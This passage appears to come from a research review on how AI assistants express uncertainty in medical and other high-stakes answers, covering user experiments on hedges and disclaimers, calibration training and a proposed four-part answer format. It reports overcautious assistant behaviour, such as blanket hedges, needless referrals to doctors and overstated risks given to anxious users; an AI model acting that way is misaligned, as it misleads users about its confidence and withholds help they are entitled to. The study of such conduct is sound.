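An imprecise estimate of a model's belief can create a false stakes effect. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 99% of the time on some questions and 80% of the time on others. The more reliable questions make up 90% of trivia but only half of medicine. If researchers ask each question five times and keep those with five identical answers, some less reliable questions will pass by chance, and they will make up a larger share of the medical questions kept. The average belief will be about 0.98 for the remaining trivia questions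 and 0.94 for the medical ones. A model that reports its belief perfectly would then be about 4 points less confident on medicine, which could be mistaken for an effect of stakes. With 20 answers per question, the difference shrinks to about 0.2 points.

Rounding can hide a real effect instead. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, 91% of the confidence figures from models not marketed for reasoning were multiples of 5%. A model that rounds 97% on trivia and 94% on medicine to 95% will show no difference between them. Researchers should ask for finer percentages and also count hedges, since a model that states 95% for both answers may still write "is" in one and "may be" in the other.

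## How cautious wording affects the people who read it

In experiments, people rely less on an AI assistant when it hedges. This helps them when its answers are wrong and they can find better ones elsewhere, but it can also discourage them from using correct answers. The most detailed experiments used answers that were wrong 37% to 50% of the time, so they provide little direct evidence about the effect of hedging on well-established facts.

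### Relying less on wrong answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on hedged medical answers. They asked 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot.

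One group saw only plain answers. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The hedged answers were chosen at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9 | 63.9 |
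| First-person hedges on half | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 |

Compared with plain answers, the first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI were the most accurate, probably because they nearly always searched the internet, while people who saw plain answers seldom did.

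The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. On these, people who saw plain answers were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI. In the group with first-person hedges, people were right on 43.6% of these questions when the AI's answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it had one. But when the AI's answer was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%.

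The net effect of adding hedges at random therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a share $a$ of the time, the change in readers' accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a$$

When the AI is right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, a hedge adds 2.7 points. The benefit disappears when the AI is right about 74% of the time, and at 95% a hedge subtracts 2.4 points. For impersonal hedges, the benefit disappears at about 57%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and people might treat a more reliable AI differently. But they still show why a result from an AI that is wrong half the time can't justify hedging answers that are nearly always right.

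The strength of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues, who found the bias against hedges in human ratings, also measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A mild hedge had little effect, since people still relied on 84% of answers that began "it's most likely". These figures are imprecise, because the reliance rate was 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure", although the two mean much the same.

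### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A hedge is useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well readers can tell which answers those are. They showed 301 people answers from three models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers estimated the models' confidence from word probabilities.

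The researchers compared readers with models by, in effect, picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking which got the higher confidence. The right answer did 75% to 78% of the time when confidence came from the models' word probabilities, but only 59% to 60% of the time when it came from readers' estimates. Guessing would give 50%. The models' usual explanations evidently left out much of the information in their word probabilities about whether an answer was right.

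In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that adds paragraphs of careful explanation might therefore gain trust just by writing more.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Readers' estimates of whether the model was right were closer to the truth in these cases, and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, when participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, their choices were no more accurate. Those who rejected the model's answer had to rely on their own knowledge, and they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right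 on 39% of the same questions.

Participants in Kim's experiment could look things up, which probably explains why hedges improved their answers. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. Recognising a doubtful answer helps most when the reader can get a better one elsewhere, so an assistant that is really unsure should usually add a referral or a source to its hedge.

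More detailed signals of uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment with displays that marked uncertainty on different parts of an AI's answer. Marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not help them spot its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that people may rely on such a display instead of checking for themselves.

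### Warnings about the assistant as a whole

Many chat products permanently display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Like a disclaimer, it is about the assistant rather than a particular answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings about health use in an experiment with 500 US participants. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

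A baseline group of 116 people saw only the standard line. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk and showed a health conversation in which the AI replied badly. Some got cards about the general risks of language models, and others got cards about the risks of using them for health. About half also read an explanation of why models make such mistakes. Everyone then viewed the same five AI conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

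The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. The health-specific cards lowered it further than the general ones. Explaining the causes had no clear additional effect. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

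Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One concluded that AI "can not be trusted", which doesn't help someone decide whether a particular answer about a drug is right.

After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but they still preferred AI for emotional companionship. People who knew least about language models had trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Only the better-informed participants became more confident about when to rely on AI. These comparisons were exploratory, and the test of knowledge had just two questions.

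More specific warnings therefore reduce trust more than the standard line does, but it isn't clear that they improve decisions, because Zhou, Tu and colleagues didn't test whether people relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones. The card groups also spent several minutes on the risks and the baseline group did not, so extra attention may explain part of the effect. Because every group saw the standard line, the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect by itself.

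A small survey by Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, raises the possibility that disclaimers increase trust. Some of its 52 participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. But the survey is weak evidence. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so their ratings can't have measured its influence very well.

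### The case that caution does harm

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that excessive caution in health answers is unethical and dangerous, especially for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with these conditions often seek reassurance about very unlikely dangers. An answer that tells them to watch for symptoms or see a doctor can reinforce the habit. The researchers expect this to cause distress and sometimes physical harm, for example through unnecessary tests or excessive washing.

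In one of their examples, a dog had passed close to a user who wasn't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities immediately about rabies. GPT-5 and a Qwen model answered that the risk was very low. In another example, doctors had found a user's chest pain harmless more than 20 times and advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried. GPT-5 advised against an emergency visit and suggested ways to manage the anxiety.

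Guo and colleagues put 21 such questions to the three assistants.

| Assistant | Advised an unnecessary medical visit (%) | Acknowledged that the risk was low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen | 0 | 100 |

This is more an argument with illustrations than a test of harm, since the researchers didn't measure whether any user became more anxious. The questions drew on the worries of two authors who have or have had OCD, and one author labelled the answers. Still, the large differences between assistants suggest that developers can avoid much of this caution.

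The examples also involve overstated risk, which is a different problem from hedging. Gemini's advice about the dog treated a negligible danger as urgent, and did so without hesitation. When an assistant confidently overstates a risk, making it sound more certain would make the answer worse. Guo and colleagues want assistants to acknowledge when a risk is low and, if the user's wording suggests anxiety, to offer help with that. They don't recommend simply reassuring everyone, because reassurance can relieve anxiety briefly while slowing recovery.

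Defenders of caution can reply that a missed emergency is much worse than a needless worry. Guo and colleagues answer that an assistant can be less cautious about a passing dog without being less cautious about a real bite, but this works only if the assistant can tell the two apart. They accept that a model that does this poorly must raise more false alarms to miss fewer emergencies. The case for blanket caution therefore weakens as models get better at judging individual cases.

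Needless referrals also burden people who aren't anxious, and audits suggest that assistants make many of them for mild complaints. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that a cold will clear up by itself, and a wrong answer would do only as much harm as a right one does good. By the earlier formula, seeing a doctor first is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.001 × 2, or 0.2% of the value of a right answer, and almost any appointment costs more than that.

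### Hedges on every answer

A hedge also loses its value when it appears on every answer. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 medical questions. It gets 99% of the 900 settled questions right and 60% of the 100 doubtful ones, so it makes 9 + 40 = 49 mistakes. A reader has time to check 100 answers, and each check reveals the truth.

| When the assistant hedges | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right | Mistakes found in 100 checks |
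|---|---|---|---|
| Only on doubtful questions | 60% | 99% | 40 |
| On every question | 95.1% | None to count | About 5 |
| Never | None to count | 95.1% | About 5 |

If the assistant hedges only on doubtful questions, the reader can check those answers and find 40 of the 49 mistakes. If it hedges on every question, the reader has to choose which answers to check at random, just as if it never hedged. Hedging on all medical questions but no trivia would be no better for this reader, who already knows which questions are medical.

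*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) provides some evidence that people discount common hedges. The study had 45 bilingual participants for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did this in both languages.

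Hedges are more common in Japanese than in English, and the models followed this pattern. When prompted to express its confidence, GPT-4o used weak phrases such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, while at least 96% of its English answers contained a moderate or strong phrase. The bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, so the additional hedging didn't make them correspondingly more cautious.

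This fits the idea that frequent hedges lose their force, but doesn't prove it. Participants also relied more on confident phrases in Japanese (79%) than in English (66%), so they may simply have been more willing to trust the AI in Japanese. The two languages also differ in much more than how often people hedge. A direct test would vary only the frequency of hedges within one language.

### How severity changes the meaning of "possibly"

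High stakes can change how people read a hedge even when its wording stays the same. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that people's reading of probability words depended on how common an event seemed and how severe it was. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes one of their experiments, in which a doctor used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. Participants stated the probability they thought the doctor had in mind.

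People generally infer a higher probability from the same wording when the condition is worse. Weber and Hilton suggested that worry draws attention to higher probabilities. Another possible explanation is that severe and mild conditions can differ in how common they are, but Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, still found an effect of severity in three studies designed to rule out that explanation.

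Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) argue in *Tactful or Doubtful?* that people use words such as "possibly" to soften bad news as well as to express doubt. Someone who says "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you" probably has little doubt. The worse the news, the more reason a speaker has to soften it, so a listener may suspect that the speaker is surer than they sound.

The earlier example of insomnia and deafness, two equally common conditions, comes from their study, which asked 810 people in France to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from each one soon. For each condition, participants rated how well probabilities from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then chose whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of doubt or tact.

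| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Share who thought the doctor was tactful | 17% | 60% |

Among people who read "possibly" the same way, the severity of the condition hardly changed the probability they gave. Severity mainly changed how many people thought the doctor was being tactful. If 60% had thought so for insomnia too, the average probability for insomnia would have been about 65%, close to the figure for deafness. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases, the averages were 57% and 56%.

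The explanation fits these results well, but participants judged the doctor's motive after giving their probabilities. Some may have called the doctor tactful because they had already chosen a high probability. Telling participants in advance whether the doctor was being tactful would test the explanation better.

These findings suggest that hedges in high-stakes answers can mislead readers in opposite directions. If an assistant is unsure and writes that a lump is "possibly" cancer, a reader who takes the word as tact will overestimate the danger. This could be especially hard on anxious users. If an assistant is 99% sure that two drugs are dangerous together but writes "possibly dangerous", a reader who takes the word as doubt will underestimate the danger. In the French study, 40% of participants took "possibly" as doubt even when the condition was deafness. Those who took it as tact still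 put the probability of deafness at only 74%.

Readers may also be less likely to attribute cautious wording to tact when it comes from an AI rather than a doctor. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question properly. Only a few suggested it was trying to appear thoughtful, avoid liability or comply with restrictions on medical advice. The AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure", which are more explicit than "possibly" and probably encouraged people to infer doubt.

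### Whether cautious wording misrepresents belief

Critics sometimes accuse cautious assistants of misrepresenting what they believe. Only some forms of caution do this, and an assistant can do it without intending to deceive.

The objection to lowering stated confidence because the stakes are high is strongest when an assistant gives a probability. If it is 99% sure of something but says it is 80% sure, it has misreported its belief. Known overconfidence could justify the lower number, but high stakes and inductive risk could not.

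A hedge can be literally true and still mislead. "Combining them might be unsafe" is true even if the danger is certain, because anything certain is also possible. But listeners usually assume that a speaker who could have made a stronger claim would have done so. If you hear that some of the guests have left, you will probably conclude that others are still there. According to *Direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, people interpret "some" differently when they think the speaker is being tactful. The same "might" can therefore mislead one reader and not another. Developers who know that many readers will take "might" as a sign of doubt can't defend it just by saying it is literally true.

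An unnecessary referral need not mislead the reader if it follows a firm answer. A referral that replaces the answer is more likely to mislead, because the reader may conclude that the assistant has no answer. "I can't advise on combining medicines" may accurately describe a rule the assistant follows, but "I don't know" is false if the assistant would give the same answer every time it was pressed for one.

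A blanket hedge can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. "This answer may be wrong" is true of all 1,000 answers in the example above, but it hides the fact that the assistant is about 99% confident in 900 of them and 60% confident in the other 100. A reader who worked out the overall accuracy and applied 95% to every answer would trust the 900 slightly too little and the other 100 far too much. The assistant would have misrepresented its beliefs by leaving out a distinction it could have made.

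### Whether readers discount conventional caution

One defense of cautious wording is that readers expect it in medical answers and allow for it. If everyone understood "probably" in a medical answer to mean 99%, an assistant that was 99% sure could say "probably" without misleading anyone. Polite phrases often work this way.

People make allowances for caution in human speakers. *Direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes studies in which listeners who thought a speaker was polite or cautious adjusted the probability of a bad outcome upwards, even when the speaker had used numbers. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber also found that context changed how certain people felt after reading an expert's numerical forecast. If an assistant has a reputation for caution, readers might therefore adjust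 its percentages too, including the accurate ones.

The experiments with AI give this reply less support. First-person hedges reduced agreement in Kim's study, and readers' confidence closely followed the wording in Steyvers's. But participants were new to these systems and had no chance to learn how the systems used hedges. Regular users of one assistant might discount its caution much more.

Even then, discounting would work only if readers adjusted by roughly the right amount. The French participants were split over what "possibly" meant for deafness, and their two readings differed by 19 percentage points. Discounting also weakens hedges that express real doubt. If an assistant writes "probably" both when it is 99% confident and when it is 60% confident, a reader who takes the word to mean 99% will be far too confident in the second case.

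Researchers could test how hedging affects readers by giving each person one of three assistants for several weeks. All three would give the same answers, but one would hedge every medical answer, one would hedge only when its confidence was low, and one would never hedge. The researchers would ask people how likely each answer was to be right and record whether they checked it. The answers should include settled ones about both serious and trivial dangers, since the severity of a danger may affect how much people discount a hedge.

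If readers discount conventional caution correctly, those who see constant hedges should rate settled answers as about 99% likely to be right just as often as those who see no hedges, and should act on them just as readily. The researchers could then give everyone the same hedged answer, in which the model's belief is only 0.60. If people used to constant hedging rated it at 95%, while people used to selective hedging rated it at 60%, the discounting would have protected readers from needless doubt but made real warnings easy to ignore.

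## Ways to report probability and stakes separately

Readers wouldn't have to guess what a hedge means if an assistant stated separately how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake could do. Medicine, weather forecasting and intelligence analysis already have rules for separating these judgments, although people often combine them in practice. Researchers have also found ways to make a model's stated confidence and its wording match its accuracy more closely. These methods usually work best on the kinds of question used to train or adjust the model.

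### Rules in medicine, weather forecasting and intelligence

Panels that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) explains. A panel first rates the certainty of the evidence about a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. It then decides separately whether to recommend the treatment strongly or weakly, considering that rating along with the treatment's harms, its cost and what patients want. A newer GRADE Book is gradually replacing the handbook.

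One example is a type of lung cancer that surgeons can't remove. High-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average. But chemotherapy is hard on patients, and some would not accept it for a few extra months. A panel may therefore recommend it only weakly, without expressing any doubt about the benefit.

In practice, the strength of a recommendation can be a poor guide to the evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that in a set of national guidelines, 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, or on no studies at all. GRADE permits this, and it can make sense in an emergency, when doctors have to act on whatever evidence they have. But the panels made strong recommendations more often when certainty was very low (60 of 67 cases) than when it was low (18 of 47).

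The Met Office, Britain's weather service, rates the likelihood of an impact separately from its severity, which is similar to stakes. According to its *Weather warnings guide*, forecasters place each warning on a grid that shows how likely the weather is to have an impact and how bad that impact would be. The position on the grid determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* gives examples of moderate, significant and extreme impacts for each type of weather.

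The colour then combines the two judgments again. A yellow wind warning can mean that some disruption to travel is very likely, or that much worse damage is possible but unlikely. The Met Office tells people to check which box on the grid has a tick, but the grid is under "Further details", so anyone who only glances at the map will miss it. An assistant that answers every medical question with "please be careful" also doesn't tell the user how likely harm is or how bad it could be, and it provides no grid with those details.

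The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to separate likelihood, or how probable an event is, from confidence, or how good the basis for that judgment is. Under its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, analysts express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "almost certain" for 95–99%. If they also give a confidence level, they must put it in a different sentence. They must also not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, which critics accuse cautious assistants of doing. A government page, *IC Analytic Standards*, dates the latest revision to June 2023.

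NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, illustrates the rule with two fictional countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and then that they have moderate confidence in this judgment. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and then express low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. Likelihood and confidence depend on many of the same facts, and the paper describes years of confusion among analysts and the officials who read their work, even with the two judgments in separate sentences. Many analysts seem to have settled on "moderate" confidence for most reports.

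| System | What it separates | How the distinction gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty of the evidence and strength of the recommendation | Readers may take "strong" to mean well supported |
| Met Office warnings | Likelihood and impact | One colour covers several combinations |
| ICD 203 | Likelihood and confidence in its basis | Both depend on the same evidence |

Only the weather warnings report the stakes directly. The intelligence rules show that a second label for confidence can make a probability harder to understand. An assistant would probably do better to give one probability and explain what could change it.

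### Confidence targets in the instructions

The simplest method for models is to state the stakes in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) proposes this for AI tests. Each question would give a confidence target and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty would be 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points for 0.9.

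Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, announced penalties for wrong answers in the same way. Kalai and colleagues want to add the targets to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also argue that stating the target makes a test fairer, because a single model could then do best at every target. Without a stated target, a cautious model and a bold one can each be right for a different use.

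Kalai and colleagues did not train a model to follow such targets. Other researchers had tried earlier, but their model abstained about equally often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces this failure partly to a step in a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose half the answers in such a group are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1 with a target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9, while an abstention gets 0 in both cases. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, which leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the first case and −4.5 and 4.5 in the second. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 and 4.5 respectively. Both groups end up with −1 and 1, so the model gets the same push away from wrong answers whether the penalty is small or large.

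The researchers removed the division. They also gradually scaled down all rewards at high targets to keep a few huge penalties from dominating training. This scaling doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small model trained this way raised its abstention rate across eight tests from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. In a separate test on competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

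However, 81% is below the highest target of 90%, and the shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On one test of such facts, the model's accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 points for a model trained only to be correct. There was no shortfall on school mathematics. The researchers did not test drug interactions, so it isn't clear whether the results would be closer to those for obscure facts or for school mathematics.

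Confidence targets keep the stakes out of the model's estimate of its own accuracy, since they only change how high that estimate must be before the model answers. But the user sees only an answer or an abstention. Someone who gets an answer at a target of 0.9 can infer that the model's estimate is above 0.9, but not whether it is 0.91 or 0.99. Someone with more to lose would have to ask again with a higher target.

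### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can instead learn to state a probability that the user can apply to any decision. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, answer it, consider how sure it was and then state its confidence. The reward for an answer with stated confidence $q$ was

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

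A model that is 95% confident in its answer has an expected reward of about 0.90 if it states 95% and 0.83 if it states 68%, so understating its confidence lowers its expected reward. The formula is the same for every question, which gives the model no incentive to state a lower number on a medical question than on a trivia question when it is equally confident in both answers.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. If it consisted only of the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score could also favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Under the logarithmic version, giving that answer and stating 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer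 at 0% confidence would earn 0. Under the Brier version, the honest answer would earn 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

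| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets (%) | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Instructing the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

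The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. A calibration error of 0.21 is far too large for a user to tell whether an answer is 90% or 99% likely to be right. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. None of the test sets was medical, legal or financial, so a developer would have to train and test the model on those subjects before relying on its numbers there. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

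### Wording that matches the belief

Most people don't expect percentages in ordinary conversation, so some researchers adjust the words instead. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite an answer after the model has produced it. The version that worked best runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group serves as the estimate of belief.
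2. A formula corrects this estimate. The researchers fit the formula to questions with known answers, so it can lower estimates that are usually too high.
3. The system looks up the corrected estimate in a list of hedging phrases and finds the five that best match it.
4. A language model rewrites the original answer using those phrases as a guide.

The correction in the second step adjusts the odds, for example by replacing them with their square root. A belief of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, would become odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. The system would then choose phrases that readers take to mean about 81%.

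To build the list, the researchers had a language model insert each phrase into various statements and had three small models rate how confident each statement sounded. They recorded the spread of the ratings as well as the average, because readers can disagree about what "probably" means.

The rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions. When the researchers fitted the correction to one set and applied it to another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. Asking a model to hedge when unsure was much less effective. Giving the rewriting model the target probability without the list of phrases produced wording that matched the target less closely.

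This method ignores stakes, so nothing built into it makes it hedge more on medicine. But the same three small models also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked these judges against a set of human ratings but did not have people read the rewritten answers and make decisions. Readers also take "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the news is worse, so a phrase that conveys the right probability in a neutral statement may overstate it in a warning about the heart.

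Another objection is that models are bad at putting probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* supports this for most of the nine models it tested, but GPT-5.4 did well. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for its choice of phrases to describe how likely an event was. Judged by the probabilities experts assign to those phrases, GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, and most of the other models were off by 24 to 41.

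The models also had to describe how uncertain each prediction was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data showed, much as intelligence analysts settled on "moderate". Including the relevant statistics in the prompt did not help. So developers can probably trust a good model to turn a probability into a phrase, but they have little reason to ask it for a second label for how firm the probability is.

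### Applying the threshold outside the model

Developers can also leave the decision to answer or abstain to ordinary software. The model gives an answer and a probability without being told the penalty for a mistake. If past results show that the model is usually too confident or not confident enough, the software corrects the probability. It then compares the probability with the threshold for that kind of decision and shows the user the answer if the probability is high enough, or an abstention or referral otherwise. The stakes can't lower the probability the model states, because the software applies them only afterward.

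When Wang and colleagues applied this rule to their hardest questions at high penalties, all ten models lost fewer points than when they chose for themselves whether to answer, but each would have scored higher by always abstaining. The rule depends on accurate confidence, so it works best combined with training such as Damani's.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* compared a model that reports a probability, to which an external rule is then applied, with a model that had learned to follow confidence targets directly. The researchers scored both on how many useful answers they gave and how many serious mistakes they made. The external rule did slightly better with a model of 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and slightly worse with one of 30 billion (0.236 against 0.261). Neither method clearly performed better, but the one with the external rule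 also shows the user a probability.

Rounding is a more serious weakness of the external rule. The model trained with Damani's method stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. Software that required 95% or 99% confidence would therefore accept only answers stated at 100%, and would treat penalty ratios of 19 and 99 alike.

Small differences between percentages near 100% are hard to verify. A model with a true error rate of 1% would answer 300 test questions without a mistake about 5% of the time. Developers who want an assistant to distinguish 99% from 99.9% on drug interactions need thousands of test questions on that subject. Without them, "over 95%" may be the most precise claim the evidence supports. Developers should apply the same standard to trivia, because a lack of test data justifies a less precise number on any subject.

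### A four-part answer

An assistant could combine these ideas in an answer with four parts: the claim and its probability, what the claim depends on for this user, the harm a mistake could do, and what to do next. The table shows such an answer for the man who uses nitroglycerin for chest pain and asks whether he can take sildenafil. The example assumes that testing has shown the assistant to be right about 99% of the time on well-documented interactions.

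| Part | Four-part answer | Blanket hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and probability | "No, don't take sildenafil while you're using nitroglycerin. I'm almost certain of this (about 99%)." | "Combining these medicines may be unsafe for some people." |
| What it depends on | "This applies even if you use nitroglycerin only occasionally. If you've already taken sildenafil, I can't tell you when nitroglycerin would be safe again, because nobody has established that." | Missing |
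| Harm from a mistake | "Together, they could make your blood pressure fall dangerously. If I'm wrong, you'd miss out on a drug you could have taken." | Missing |
| What to do next | "Ask your doctor or pharmacist about other treatments. If you've taken sildenafil and get chest pain, don't use nitroglycerin. Call an ambulance and tell them what you took." | "I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional." |

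The hedge might still keep this man safe, because even a modest chance of a dangerous fall in blood pressure is a good reason to avoid a drug he can do without. But if the assistant hedges the same way about a harmless combination, he can't tell which warning matters. The four-part answers to the two questions would instead differ in every part.

The third part describes the harm from both possible mistakes. If the assistant said only that a mistake could be dangerous, the reader might think the danger lay in following its advice, when doing so would cause little harm even if the advice were wrong.

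The second part matters more when the user leaves something out. Suppose he mentions only a "heart spray", and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance it contains a nitrate. If sildenafil is dangerous with 99% of nitrate sprays and 5% of others, the probability of danger is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 61%. Stating only "61%" would be accurate, but it would be more helpful to say "If the label lists a nitrate, I'm almost certain you shouldn't combine them", because he can then remove most of the doubt by checking the label.

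The assistant often can't know how much a user has at stake. The four-part answer partly avoids this problem because the assistant can describe the harm without knowing how much it matters to this person, just as weather forecasters warn of road closures without knowing who plans to drive. A patient and a novelist checking a plot can use the same answer, though the novelist can ignore the advice about ambulances. If the best next step depends on the user's situation, the assistant can ask about it or give advice for each case, as GRADE panels do when they allow for patients choosing differently.

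*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research showing that people with weak numerical skills often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and that doctors can struggle with them too. But people disagree widely about what words such as "possible" mean, so replacing numbers with words would not solve the problem. Giving both, as in "almost certain (about 99%)", lets each clarify the other. If assistants used such words as consistently as ODNI requires of its analysts, regular users could also learn what they mean.

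Length is another drawback. Readers in Steyvers's experiment trusted longer explanations more, so an answer with four parts could lead readers to trust it more than they should. The assistant should leave out any part that wouldn't affect what the reader does. The answer "Mercury" needs no statement of harm, and someone with chest pain should see the advice to call an ambulance first.

### Testing the format on readers

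The studies of these methods do not show whether people make better decisions with a four-part answer. Damani and colleagues scored stated confidence against known answers, and Yeh and colleagues used language models as readers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* leaves consequences and next steps for future work. The experiments by Kim, Steyvers and their colleagues involved people, but tested expressions of uncertainty without a separate statement of harm.

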